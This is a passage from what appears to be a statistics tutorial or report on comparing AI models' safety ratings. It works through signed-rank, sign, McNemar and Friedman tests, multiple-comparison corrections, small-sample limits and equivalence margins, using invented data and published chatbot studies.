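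His argument depends on the null hypothesis that two systems have equal averages, which makes the extra rejections false positives. An evaluator who instead tests whether two models are interchangeable is right to reject that hypothesis for X and Y, which behave very differently, but would be wrong to conclude that X is safer. Averages are also a doubtful way to summarize ordinal scores, so the t-test's success at comparing them does not show that it is the better test for a safety scale. Still, safety scores are prone to this kind of asymmetry, since a model that nearly always scores 5 has far more room to fall than to rise.

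Listing the differences is more useful than testing them for symmetry first. *Time for a change* (2016), a tutorial on comparing machine-learning methods, points out that passing a symmetry test does not prove that the differences are symmetric, and that the additional test would itself require a correction for multiple testing. The differences between A and C are two 0s, five 1s, three 2s, one 3 and one 4. None favours C, so no hidden group of bad failures by A could reverse the conclusion.

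The signed-rank test uses the differences between two models' scores, so it is misleading here too to call it a comparison of medians, as software guides often do. Model A's median is 5 and C's is 3, but the median of the twelve differences between them is only 1. The test can be read as a test of the median difference only if the differences are distributed symmetrically.

### How large the difference is

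The matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation turns the two rank sums into an effect size:

r = (positive sum − negative sum) / (positive sum + negative sum)

For A and B, this is (28 − 8) / 36 = 0.56. It is 1, the maximum, for A and C and for B and C, since neither comparison has a negative difference. *Bayesian Rank-Based Hypothesis Testing for the Rank Sum Test* (2017) also describes it as the difference between the proportions of pairs that favour each side, which holds only if all the ranks are equal. For A and B, the difference in proportions is 6/8 − 2/8 = 0.50, slightly lower because it gives no extra weight to A's two-point win.

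This correlation measures how consistently the differences favour one model, and it ignores ties. For B against C it is 1, the maximum, even though the two models tied on five of the twelve prompts. The correlation should therefore appear next to the numbers of wins, losses and ties.

Another common effect size, also written r, is the test's z-value divided by the square root of the number of pairs. Skaik and colleagues reported values of 0.55 to 0.74 for the two ChatGPT versions against Gemini, which they classed as large, and 0.01 to 0.08 between the ChatGPT versions. The two measures have different maximums. If one chatbot won on all 21 questions, by a different margin each time, the rank-biserial correlation would be 1 but z/√n would be only 0.88. For the invented data, z/√n is 0.44 for A and B, 0.82 for A and C and 0.70 for B and C, counting all twelve prompts in n.

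Neither a p-value nor an unsigned effect size shows which model did better. In the shoulder study, p was below 0.01 for both ChatGPT versions against Gemini on every quality scale. ChatGPT did better on accuracy, clarity, relevance, completeness and usefulness, but Gemini did better on sources.

The Hodges-Lehmann estimate gives the difference between the two models in points on the scale. To compute it, the analyst averages every pair of differences, including each difference paired with itself, and takes the median of these averages. With twelve prompts, there are 12 × 13 / 2 = 78 averages, and the 14th smallest and 14th largest are the limits of the 95% confidence interval.

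| | A − B | A − C | B − C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.42 | 1.50 | 1.08 |
| Hodges-Lehmann estimate | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 95% interval | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2.5 | 0 to 2 |
| Estimate with ties dropped | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The last row shows why the ties should stay in. Without them, B appears to lead C by more than A does, even though A has the higher average. According to the University of Minnesota's notes, ties should affect only the test, never the estimate, and R is wrong to change both. *Errors in wilcox family functions*, a report to R's developers, also describes how R removed zeros before it took the median. Anyone who uses R's estimate on tied safety scores should check it by hand or against the mean difference.

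The interval for B and C includes zero, although the p-value was 0.016. The test drops the five ties, while the interval counts them as differences of zero. With so many ties, the interval tends to be wider than necessary. A model that already scores 5 can't gain another point, so the estimate is best read as a typical difference rather than a literal shift.

### Are the steps on the scale comparable?

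The signed-rank test assumes more about the scale than the Friedman test does, because it uses differences between scores rather than just their ranks within a prompt. On prompt 1, A scored 5 and B scored 4. On prompt 12, B scored 4 and A scored 3. The signed-rank test gives both differences the same rank, which assumes that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, and an ordinal scale doesn't guarantee that.

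Demšar describes the assumption as only qualitative, since larger differences count more but their exact sizes do not matter. This requires less than averaging does, but more than just the order of the scores. Textbooks disagree about whether ordinal scores meet the assumption. Urbano reviewed 25 textbooks, and among those with a guide to choosing a test, five listed the signed-rank test for ordinal data and one listed it for interval data. The one that listed it for interval data argued that if differences can be ordered, the original scores must have equal steps.

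Changing the numbers on the scale can change the test's result, even if every answer stays in the same order. An evaluator who believes that only the best answers are safe might record a 5 as a 10. Another who sees the main divide between 3 and 4 might record a 4 as a 9 and a 5 as a 10.

| Values for the five scores | Signed-rank p, A and B | Sign test p, A and B | Friedman Q, all three models |
|---|---|---|---|
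| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.234 | 0.289 | 14.11 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 | 0.148 | 0.289 | 14.11 |
| 1, 2, 3, 9, 10 | 0.305 | 0.289 | 14.11 |

In the second row, B's win on prompt 12 shrinks to one of the two smallest differences. The rank sums become 29.5 and 6.5, and the p-value falls from 0.234 to 0.148. In the third row, the same win becomes one of the largest differences, and the p-value rises to 0.305. All of these p-values are above 0.05, but relabelling could easily move a result near 0.05 across the threshold. The comparisons with C are not affected, because A and B never scored below C on any prompt, and that remains true under any relabelling that preserves the order.

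The sign test avoids the problem because it counts only wins and losses. For the two comparisons with C, it gives the same p-values as the signed-rank test, 0.002 and 0.016. For A and B, with six wins and two losses, it gives the p-value of 0.289 calculated earlier. Demšar would split the four ties evenly between the models, because he counts ties as support for the null hypothesis. This gives eight wins and four losses and raises p to 0.388. Dropping the ties is also valid, but then the result applies only to prompts on which the models differ.

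The sign test has lower power, however, because it ignores the sizes of the margins. Suppose a model wins on six of eight prompts and loses the other two by the smallest margins, with no two margins equal. The rank sums are 33 and 3, and the signed-rank p-value is 10/256 = 0.039. The sign test gives a p-value of 0.289, and would give the same value if the two losses had been the largest margins.

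With many prompts and normally distributed differences, the sign test needs about one and a half times as many prompts as the signed-rank test to reach the same power. *Bayesian Rank-Based Hypothesis Testing for the Rank Sum Test* gives this ratio for all distributions, but the ratio varies with the distribution's shape. When most differences are close to the centre and a few are extreme, the sign test can be more powerful.

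The signed-rank test is a reasonable default for safety scores with clearly defined and roughly even steps. If the steps are hard to compare, or if a plausible relabelling of the scores changes the result, the sign test is safer.

### How the paired tests performed in simulations

Arawjo tested these methods on simulated data designed to resemble small AI evaluations. For scores from 1 to 5, he drew values from 13 distributions and rounded them to the scale. Some distributions were concentrated near the top or bottom, and others had two peaks. He combined each distribution with seven levels of measurement noise and with true differences between the models of 0, 0.2 and 0.4 standard deviations. He reported false-positive rates for 20, 30, 50, 75 and 100 items, with 300 simulated datasets for each combination of settings.

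The table gives averages over all these settings, for tests at the 5% level.

| Test | False positives, 1–5 scores | Power, 1–5 scores | False positives, binary scores | Power, binary scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | 4.7% | 0.49 | 2.8% | 0.37 |
| Signed-rank | 4.1% | 0.47 | 2.7% | 0.35 |
| Sign test | 2.5% | 0.41 | 1.0% | 0.28 |
| McNemar, exact | – | – | 1.0% | 0.28 |
| McNemar, mid-p | – | – | 1.9% | 0.33 |

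On the five-point scale, the false positive rate averaged below 5% for all three tests. The highest rate in any setting was 8.7% for the signed-rank test and 9.0% for the t-test, but with only 300 datasets per setting, some rates that high would occur by chance even if the true rate were 5% in every setting.

The signed-rank test had about two percentage points less power than the t-test and about six more than the sign test. Part of its advantage over the sign test probably comes from how the software calculated the p-values. An exact test on coarse scores can rarely reach the 5% false positive rate it is allowed, because its p-values can take only certain values. The sign test's rate was only half of what was allowed. The power figures are averages over small and moderate differences and several sample sizes, so they don't predict the power of any one study.

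Arawjo found that no test was clearly best, but recommends the signed-rank test for scores that are not binary. He argues that it is slightly more cautious in small samples, makes no parametric assumptions, and is already familiar in many fields. However, on five-point scores it was more cautious by less than one percentage point, and it still requires symmetry, though not a normal distribution.

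The simulations don't address Urbano's objection, because when there was no true difference, both models' simulated scores came from the same distribution, which makes the differences symmetric. Arawjo also ran a check on real benchmark results, where he created the "no difference" case by randomly swapping the two models' scores on each item. This makes the differences symmetric too. The low false-positive rates therefore apply to interchangeable models, not to models like X and Y, which have equal averages but fail in different ways. The real data also contained no five-point scores, because he struggled to find large benchmarks that used them.

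### McNemar's test for safe-or-unsafe scores

With binary scores, every non-zero difference has the same size, so all the ranks are equal and the exact signed-rank test becomes a sign test. The exact version of McNemar's test is also a sign test, which is why the sign test and McNemar's test have identical figures in the table. The signed-rank test appears more powerful on binary scores only because Arawjo's simulation must have used an approximate p-value for it.

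If scores of 4 and 5 count as safe, Model A was safe and Model C unsafe on seven prompts, and the reverse never happened. The exact p-value is 2/128 = 0.016. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed split, here 1/128, which leaves 0.008. B and C split six to none, which gives an exact p-value of 0.031 and a mid-p value of 0.016. A and B split two to one, which gives 1.0 and 0.625.

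The exact test is too conservative when the models' scores differ on only a few prompts, and the adjustment compensates for this. In Arawjo's simulations, it raised power from 0.28 to 0.33 and kept the false positive rate at 1.9% on average. Unlike the exact version, it does not guarantee a rate below 5%. Arawjo recommends it for binary scores, partly because the signed-rank test conflicted about three times as often with the confidence interval that his software prints beside the p-value.

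The two versions can lead to different conclusions even in a fairly large evaluation. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) gave the same 200 harmful English requests to several open models and had a judge label each answer safe or unsafe. Google's Gemma-4-31B gave unsafe answers to 13 requests (6.5%) and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B to 26 (13.0%). If no request got an unsafe answer from both models, the split is 26 to 13, with an exact p-value of 0.053 and a mid-p value of 0.038. If some requests did, both values would be lower, as in Shen and colleagues' comparison of biased judgments.

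The overlap also matters when two models have equal totals. Two versions of the Swiss model Apertus, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, each gave 17 unsafe answers. McNemar's test gives p = 1 whether both failed on the same 17 requests or each failed on a different 17. In the second case, the choice of model would determine which requests got an unsafe answer, so evaluators should publish all four counts: both models safe, both unsafe, only the first safe, and only the second safe.

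## Choosing the follow-up procedure and correcting for many comparisons

Each signed-rank p-value for the invented dataset is calculated as if its pair of models were the only one tested. At the 5% level, a single comparison of two equally safe models has a 5% chance of a false positive. With three independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Comparisons that share a model are correlated, which lowers the chance to about 12% for three equally safe models and many prompts.

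The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of models, because k models form k(k − 1)/2 pairs. Four models form 6 pairs, and the 11 models in Abhishek and colleagues' study form 55. Testing every pair within each theme multiplies this by the number of themes, so four models and five themes give 30 comparisons. Evaluators who only want to know how one model compares with the others need just k − 1 tests, or 10 for 11 models. Demšar advises against testing all the pairs in that case, because the extra tests are unnecessary and reduce power.

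### Defining the family of comparisons

A correction applies to a family of tests, the set of comparisons over which the evaluators want to limit errors. With four models and five themes, they could treat the six comparisons within each theme as a family. This keeps the risk of any false positive at 5% within a theme, but the risk across five independent themes could reach 23%. Treating all 30 comparisons as one family keeps the overall risk at 5%, but dividing 0.05 by 30 instead of 6 lowers the threshold from 0.0083 to 0.0017.

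Which comparisons to include in the family depends on what the evaluators plan to claim. If they will highlight whichever theme shows the largest gap, the family has to include all 30 comparisons, because they picked that gap from among 30. A hospital that cares only about medical dosing can reasonably use the six comparisons in that theme. A common compromise is to make the six overall comparisons the main family and call the results for each theme exploratory. The evaluators should record their choice before they see the scores, because otherwise they could pick the family that makes a favoured result significant.

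Published studies often define the family narrowly. Skaik and colleagues compared three pairs of chatbots on seven ratings, or 21 comparisons, but they divided 0.05 by three to get a threshold of 0.017. Counting all 21 would have lowered it to 0.0024. They give the p-values for ChatGPT against Gemini only as "<0.01", so readers can't tell which would have passed the lower threshold.

*Do large language models differ in their pharmacology-related response quality*, a study of questions about drugs in oral surgery, compared ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on three sections of 12 questions each. Its corrected p-values only make sense if the researchers corrected for the three pairs of models in each section, not for all nine comparisons. This choice did not change which comparisons were significant. Four were, with corrected p-values of 0.002 to 0.006, and all four would stay below 0.05 if tripled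 to correct for all nine comparisons. Readers can check this only if a study reports its p-values precisely.

### What the correction controls

Most corrections control the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false positive in the family. Others control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. If evaluators control the false discovery rate at 5% and 20 of their 30 comparisons are significant, they should expect about one of the 20 to be a false positive.

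Family-wise control is better for comparing algorithms because readers tend to take each published claim, such as "A is safer than C", on its own. Demšar considers the false discovery rate less suitable for a different reason, which is that researchers have to decide what rate is acceptable. This objection is weak because the usual 5% family-wise rate is also a choice. The false discovery rate suits a first screening of many themes, where missing a dangerous weakness is worse than rechecking a harmless one.

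### Bonferroni, Holm, Shaffer and Benjamini-Hochberg

The table shows four corrections of the three signed-rank p-values from the invented dataset.

| Comparison | Uncorrected | Bonferroni | Holm | Shaffer | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| B and C | 0.016 | 0.047 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| A and B | 0.234 | 0.70 | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.234 |

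The Bonferroni correction multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. It doesn't require the tests to be independent, because the chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, however the tests are related. Correlation only makes the correction stricter than necessary. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) is therefore mistaken in listing the lack of independence between pairwise tests as a problem with the correction's assumptions, and Demšar's paper also mistakenly describes the correction as assuming independence.

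Holm's procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With three tests, it multiplies the smallest by 3, the next by 2 and the largest by 1. If a corrected value is smaller than the one before it, the procedure raises it to match. It then rejects the null hypotheses in order, stopping at the first corrected value above the significance level. The multiplier can fall because, if the first rejection was correct, only two null hypotheses remain that could be true. Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and never rejects fewer hypotheses, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni except simplicity.

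Shaffer's procedure also uses the logical links between pairs. With three models, if A and C differ in safety, B can't be equal to both, so at least one of the other two null hypotheses is also false. After the first rejection, at most one true null hypothesis remains, and the other two p-values need no correction. With four models, Shaffer's multipliers are 6, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1, compared with 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 for Holm's. This logic is strictly valid for differences in average safety but not for win rates, because A and B can beat each other equally often, and so can B and C, while A still usually beats C.

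Shaffer's procedure can change whether a published result is significant. On the multiple-choice questions in the oral surgery study, the Bonferroni-corrected p-value for ChatGPT and Gemini was 0.094, so the uncorrected value was 0.031. Holm's procedure would give 0.063. But because ChatGPT and Claude differed significantly in that section (corrected p = 0.003), Shaffer's procedure would leave 0.031 uncorrected, and the difference between ChatGPT and Gemini would be significant.

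García and Herrera (2008), in *An Extension on “Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets”*, compared five learning algorithms on 30 datasets. Of the ten pairs, four differed significantly under Bonferroni's threshold, five under Holm's procedure, six under Shaffer's and eight under the Bergmann-Hommel procedure. The Bergmann-Hommel procedure checks every combination of null hypotheses that could all be true at once, of which there are 51 for five algorithms and 21,146 for nine.

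Benjamini-Hochberg controls the false discovery rate. It multiplies each p-value by the number of tests and divides the result by the p-value's rank, counting from the smallest, so the second-smallest of three becomes 0.016 × 3/2 = 0.023. If a larger p-value gets a smaller corrected value than a p-value below it, the lower one takes that corrected value too. Although its standard is looser than that of Shaffer's procedure, Benjamini-Hochberg gives the comparison of B and C a higher corrected value in this example because it ignores the logical links between the hypotheses.

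### Romano-Wolf and the simulated comparison

The Romano-Wolf procedure measures the correlation between comparisons instead of assuming the worst case. It resamples the prompts, as Abhishek and colleagues did, and keeps all the models' scores on each prompt together. For every pair of models, it calculates how many standard errors the average difference in the new sample lies from the original one, and it records the largest distance across pairs. After thousands of draws, the 95th percentile of these values becomes the threshold. The procedure then removes the pairs whose original difference, in standard errors, exceeds the threshold and repeats the calculation for the rest, with a lower threshold. It produces its own p-values, based on averages, so it replaces the Wilcoxon test.

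Arawjo tested the Bonferroni, Holm, Shaffer and Benjamini-Hochberg corrections on simulated data for 3 to 20 models and 15 to 1,000 items, with 500 datasets per combination of settings. He applied the corrections to signed-rank p-values for five-point scores and to McNemar mid-p values for binary scores. Power here means how often the best model differed significantly from every other model, which is a demanding standard.

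| Procedure | False positives, 1–5 scores | Power, 1–5 scores | False positives, binary scores | Power, binary scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.9% | 38.2% | 2.3% | 21.0% |
| Holm | 2.9% | 39.4% | 2.3% | 21.9% |
| Shaffer | 2.9% | 40.5% | 2.3% | 22.8% |
| Romano-Wolf | 4.3% | 40.5% | 3.5% | 22.8% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 3.2% | 44.4% | 2.5% | 26.0% |
| Nemenyi | 0.6% | 31.9% | 0.0% | 7.8% |

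The false-positive rates come from simulations in which all the models were equal. Bonferroni, Holm and Shaffer have identical rates because they multiply the smallest p-value by the same number and find no differences unless the result is significant. The simulations also favor Benjamini-Hochberg. When no models differ, every discovery is false, so controlling the false discovery rate also controls the family-wise error rate. This is no longer guaranteed once some models differ, as they usually do, so the method's higher power may come with a higher family-wise error rate.

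Arawjo recommends Shaffer's procedure for fewer than 30 items and Romano-Wolf for 30 or more, because Romano-Wolf relies on resampling, which is unreliable with few items. On real binary benchmark results with ten items, Romano-Wolf produced a false positive 7.8% of the time, compared with 0.4% for Shaffer. With more items, Romano-Wolf's rate gets closer to the intended 5%, while Shaffer's stays below it. For five-point scores and 100 items, the rates were 4.8% for Romano-Wolf and 3.3% for Shaffer.

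There is little reason to switch at 30, however, because the two procedures have the same average power in the table. Shaffer's procedure also keeps the signed-rank p-values, which matters to an evaluator who chose that test to avoid averaging ordinal scores. Arawjo makes an exception for binary data in which any model has fewer than five results of the rarer kind, and recommends Shaffer's procedure for all the comparisons in that case. Safety data often meet this condition. In Shi and colleagues' vitamin D study, for example, ChatGPT gave two unsafe answers to 44 questions.

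### The dispute over mean ranks

The last row of the table shows the Nemenyi test, which Demšar recommended in 2006 for comparing all pairs after a Friedman test. It uses the average ranks from the Friedman test and declares two models different if these are at least

CD = q × √(k(k + 1) / 6n)

apart, where k is the number of models, n is the number of prompts, and q allows for the number of comparisons. For three models at the 5% level, q is 2.343. With twelve prompts, this critical difference is 2.343 × √(12/72) = 0.96.

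The average ranks in the invented dataset are 2.58 for A, 2.13 for B and 1.29 for C. Only A and C are far enough apart to differ significantly under the Nemenyi test, so it doesn't detect the difference between B and C that Holm's procedure detected. The test separates B from neither A nor C. Demšar says the data are insufficient to place such a model, and calls it "a statistical nonsense" to conclude that the model belongs in a group with both of the others, since those two differ.

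The test misses the difference between B and C because its formula, like the uncorrected Friedman formula, assumes there are no ties. Applying the same tie correction (multiplying the critical difference by √0.729) reduces the critical difference to 0.82, just below their gap of 0.83. Ties probably also explain much of the test's weak performance in Arawjo's simulations, where its false-positive rate was 1.9% for continuous scores, 0.6% for five-point scores and zero for binary ones.

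In *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015) raised the more basic objection that the result of comparing two models can depend on how other models scored. Their first example compares five algorithms on 20 datasets, where higher scores are better and receive higher ranks.

| Algorithm | Score on datasets 1–10 | Score on datasets 11–20 | Average rank |
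|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 80 | 2.0 |
| B | 80 | 50 | 3.5 |
| C | 55 | 45 | 1.5 |
| D | 60 | 85 | 3.5 |
| E | 65 | 90 | 4.5 |

A and B each beat the other by 30 points on ten datasets, so the sign test, the signed-rank test and the t-test all give p = 1. But C, D and E all score between A and B on the first ten datasets, which puts A four ranks behind B. On the other ten, none of them scores between A and B, so A is only one rank ahead. Their average ranks therefore differ by 1.5, which exceeds the threshold of about 1.4, and the mean-rank test finds a significant difference between A and B.

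Including other models can also make the mean-rank test miss a real difference. In another example from Benavoli and colleagues, B is usually better than A, and three much stronger algorithms always take the top ranks. On 20 datasets, the sign test detects the difference between A and B 94% of the time, but the mean-rank test detects it less than 5% of the time. The mean-rank test's threshold rises with the number of algorithms, and with five algorithms B would have to beat A on all 20 datasets. Benavoli and colleagues recommend using the signed-rank or sign test for each pair, with a correction.

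Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023), in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations*, replied that the results of corrected Wilcoxon tests also depend on which other algorithms are in the pool. They took results for 23 algorithms on 108 datasets, kept four algorithms fixed, and added every possible set of four others in turn. After Holm's correction, the significant differences among the fixed four formed four different patterns, and the most common appeared in only 1,876 of the 3,876 sets.

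In the invented dataset, too, adding a fourth model would raise the number of pairs from three to six and the Bonferroni-corrected p-value for B and C from 0.047 to 0.094, whatever the new model scored. Under Holm's procedure, the corrected p-value would be between 0.031 and 0.078, depending on the new model's results. A developer could exploit this by adding models until its own was no longer significantly less safe than the best one. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues would drop the correction and show each pair's average difference, its wins, ties and losses, and its uncorrected p-value, interpreted only as a description of the datasets tested.

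Their criticism is correct, but dependence on the other models in the pool is a more serious problem for the mean-rank test than for corrected Wilcoxon tests. Adding models can make the mean-rank test produce a significant result for two evenly matched models. The uncorrected Wilcoxon p-value for a pair doesn't depend on the other models, and a correction can only raise it. If a report gives the uncorrected p-values and the number of comparisons, readers can undo the correction or apply their own. Dropping the correction would be risky in a safety evaluation with 30 comparisons, because readers are likely to treat every p-value below 0.05 as a finding.

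The Nemenyi test is still used, and it has an advantage when there are many models and few blocks. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) compares seven ways of generating explanations on six datasets. The critical difference was 3.68 ranks out of a possible 6, but the test separated some of the template-based methods from those based on language models. Signed-rank tests could not have done so, because their smallest possible p-value with six datasets is 0.031, which a Bonferroni correction for 21 pairs raises to 0.66.

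### Does the Friedman test have to be significant first?

Many studies compare pairs only if the Friedman test is significant. The narrativity study, for example, skipped the follow-up for the one measure on which the Friedman test gave p = 0.10. But the Bonferroni, Holm and Shaffer procedures control the family-wise error rate without this requirement, so adding it can only remove findings.

Requiring a significant Friedman test before the pairwise tests can't replace the correction either, except with three models. If all three are equal, the Friedman test limits the risk of a false positive to 5%. If one differs, at most one pair is still equal, and the single test of that pair has a 5% risk. With four models, if three are equal and the fourth is clearly worse, the Friedman test will almost always be significant. That leaves three uncorrected tests of equal pairs, each with a 5% risk.

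The two stages can disagree because the Friedman test pools the evidence from all the models, so several small differences can add up to a significant result even if no single pair passes a corrected threshold. In Demšar's example with four algorithms, the Friedman test was significant, but the best and worst average ranks were 1.18 apart, less than the 1.25 needed for significance in the Nemenyi test. Similarly, Contreras found a significant ANOVA result for 20 models but no significant difference among the 190 pairs. Demšar saw such disagreements in only a few of about a thousand experiments, but they are probably more common with few prompts and many models.

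Pairwise tests can also find a difference when the Friedman test does not. One unsafe model among many equally safe ones may not shift the Friedman statistic enough to reach significance, and the signed-rank test can detect differences from the size of the gaps between scores, which the Friedman test ignores. Running pairwise tests only after a significant Friedman result would miss both kinds of difference.

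In practice, requiring a significant overall test before comparing pairs often doesn't change the conclusions. *Evaluation of generative AI-driven chatbots as sources of consumer health information* compared pairs even though its overall test of safety gave p = 0.797, and it found no significant differences. None was possible, because the largest gap was one unsafe answer against three, for which the smallest possible exact McNemar p-value is 0.5. In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, 300 repeated analyses compared student essays on four topics that human graders had scored about equally. The overall test gave a false positive in 15 analyses and the corrected pairwise tests in 11, and requiring both to be significant still left 11 false positives.

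Evaluators who care about particular pairs can therefore test them directly, with a correction for multiple comparisons, and report the Friedman test as a summary. If they prefer to test pairs only when the Friedman test is significant, they should say so in advance and apply that rule to every result. Running a separate Friedman test for each of five themes also requires a separate correction across those five tests.

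## What a small number of prompts can show

With very few prompts, an exact test may be unable to give a p-value below 0.05, however lopsided the scores are. In the signed-rank test, the most extreme outcome is that every non-zero difference favours the same model. With n non-zero differences, two of the 2ⁿ equally likely sign patterns are this extreme, one for each model, so

smallest p = 2 / 2ⁿ.

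GraphPad's *Why can't the Wilcoxon matched pair test ever report a P value*, a help page from a maker of statistics software, derives the same minimum two-sided P values from coin-toss probabilities. They are 0.125 for four differences, 0.0625 for five and 0.031 for six. With five or fewer, the test has no power at the 0.05 level.

A Bonferroni correction raises the requirement, because the p-value then has to fall below 0.05 divided by the number of pairs.

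| Models | Pairs | Threshold | Non-zero differences needed | Smallest p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.0167 | 7 | 0.0156 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.0083 | 8 | 0.0078 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.0050 | 9 | 0.0039 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.0033 | 10 | 0.0020 |

Holm's and Shaffer's procedures don't help here, since the smallest p-value has to pass the same threshold before they relax it for the others.

These minimums assume that every non-zero difference favors the same model. If one difference favors the other model and all the differences are the same size, the p-value is 2(n + 1) / 2ⁿ, so it takes nine differences to get below 0.05 and eleven to get below the threshold for three models. Ties increase the number of prompts needed. In the invented dataset, 11 of the 36 comparisons between two scores are ties, and at that rate it takes about ten prompts to produce seven non-zero differences.

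Studies in other fields have run into this limit. *Effects of spaced k-mers on alignment-free genotyping*, a genetics study, had nine pairs of results and 24 tests. The smallest possible p-value was 0.004, or about 0.09 after a Bonferroni correction, so no result could have been significant after correction. The study reported uncorrected p-values with a warning. *A modular deep learning architecture for interpretable disease prediction* compared machine-learning models on five pairs of results each and acknowledged that p could not fall below 0.0625. It still concluded that the differences between the models were within the range of chance variation, but a test that can't reach significance doesn't support that conclusion.

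### One theme at a time

In the invented dataset, Model A never scores below Model C. Comparing the two over all twelve prompts gives p = 0.002, but each theme has only four prompts.

| Theme | A's average lead over C | Non-zero differences | Signed-rank p, A and C | Exact Friedman p, all three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 1.75 | 4 | 0.125 | 0.037 |
| Medical dosing | 1.25 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
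| Harassment | 1.50 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

Every signed-rank p-value in the table is the smallest possible for its number of differences. The p-values would be the same if C had scored 1 on each prompt where it scored below A. Reporting "no significant difference on self-harm" from these scores would be accurate but misleading, because no set of scores on four prompts could have produced a significant difference.

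The Friedman test did fall below 0.05 on self-harm, because its limit is lower. Without ties, its exact p-value for k models on n prompts is smallest when every prompt ranks the models in the same order, which gives

smallest p = k! / (k!)ⁿ = (k!)¹⁻ⁿ.

| Prompts | Signed-rank, two models | Friedman, three models | Friedman, four models | Friedman, five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.167 | 0.042 | 0.008 |
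| 3 | 0.25 | 0.028 | 0.002 | < 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.005 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |

A Friedman test of three models on three prompts can therefore give a p-value as low as 0.028, although a signed-rank test of any two of them cannot go below 0.25. Three models can finish in six orders instead of two, so they are less likely to repeat the same order on every prompt by chance. Ties weaken this effect by reducing the number of possible orders. On the self-harm prompts, one row has six possible arrangements and the other three rows have three each, which makes 162 in total. Six of these are as extreme as the real scores, so the p-value is 6/162 = 0.037, which rises to 0.11 after correcting for the three themes.

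A follow-up test based on the Friedman rank sums can reach a smaller p-value than the signed-rank test. In *Exact p-values for pairwise comparison of Friedman rank sums*, Eisinga, Heskes and colleagues (2017) propose an exact test that compares the rank sums of two models. With three models on three prompts, its smallest possible p-value is 2/216 = 0.009. The p-value can be this small because the test also uses the third model's position. If all three models are equally safe, A beats C on half of the prompts, but A comes first and C last on only a sixth. The result for A and C therefore depends on how B scored, which Benavoli and colleagues raised as an objection to mean-rank tests.

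### A difference overall but in no section

*Do large language models differ in their pharmacology-related response quality* used 36 questions, divided by format into three sections of 12. Two surgeons rated each answer on three criteria, for a maximum of 15 points. Claude scored higher than Gemini in every section, but the difference was significant only when all 36 questions were analyzed together.

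| Section | Claude, mean | Gemini, mean | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 14.75 | 14.17 | 0.352 |
| Multiple-choice | 14.75 | 14.33 | 0.750 |
| True/false | 14.75 | 14.00 | 0.094 |
| All 36 questions | 14.75 | 14.17 | 0.006 |

The article reports 0.094 for the multiple-choice section in its text but 0.750 in its results table. The table is probably right, since its value matches the effect size beside it.

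The true/false result seems to be an example of this limit. The corrected p-value of 0.094 is three times 2/64, the exact test's p-value when two models differ on six questions and the same model does better on all six. If that is what happened, Claude did better on six questions, and the result missed significance because the other six were ties.

The abstract describes the lack of a significant difference in any section as "indicating clinical equivalence". The overall result contradicts this, because it is good evidence that Claude scored higher on questions of this kind. The lead was only 0.58 points out of 15, which may well make no difference to a patient. But that judgment depends on the size of the gap, which the section p-values don't measure.

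The questions also covered five clinical domains, such as antibiotics and drug interactions, with about seven questions in each. These domains are closer to what this report calls themes. With three models and seven questions, the difference between two models could have passed the corrected threshold only if one had beaten the other on every question in the domain.

### Why a non-significant result does not show equivalence

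*Evaluation of generative AI-driven chatbots as sources of consumer health information* tested five chatbots on 20 prompts about hand, foot and mouth disease. ChatGPT gave one unsafe answer (5%), Doubao gave three (15%), and the other three chatbots were in between. Cochran's Q test found no significant difference among the five (p = 0.797).

That p-value is consistent with the chatbots being equally safe, but also with one giving unsafe answers far more often than another. By the Bonett-Price method, which Arawjo recommends for paired binary scores, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between Doubao and ChatGPT runs from 8 percentage points in Doubao's favour to 26 points in ChatGPT's. This assumes that Doubao also failed the prompt that ChatGPT failed. If it didn't, the interval is wider, from 12 points in Doubao's favour to 31 in ChatGPT's.

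The researchers chose 20 prompts to cover the topic and keep the rating work manageable, and they caution that the results "do not demonstrate comparable or interchangeable performance". Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) give a similar warning in *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, their study of diabetic kidney disease. Six chatbots answered 42 questions, and the number of unsafe answers ranged from three to seven per chatbot (p = 0.726). Even with about twice as many questions, the study was too small to rule out modest differences.

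To show that two models are equivalent, evaluators have to decide in advance on a margin, the largest difference in safety that they would accept as unimportant. They then calculate a confidence interval for the difference and claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies within the margin in both directions. They usually use a 90% interval, which amounts to two tests at the 5% level, one for each end.

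For Models A and B in the invented dataset, the 90% interval for the average difference runs from −0.05 to 0.88 points. Evaluators could call the two models equivalent only if they treated differences of up to about 0.9 points as unimportant. Few people would accept that margin, because it is nearly a quarter of the scale's range.

The margin depends on how serious the consequences of a difference would be, which can't be determined statistically. Half a point might be acceptable for tone in answers about harassment but not for medication doses. For binary scores, a margin of five percentage points means accepting up to five more unsafe answers per hundred. Choosing the margin after seeing the interval defeats the purpose, because it is always possible to pick one wide enough to contain the interval.

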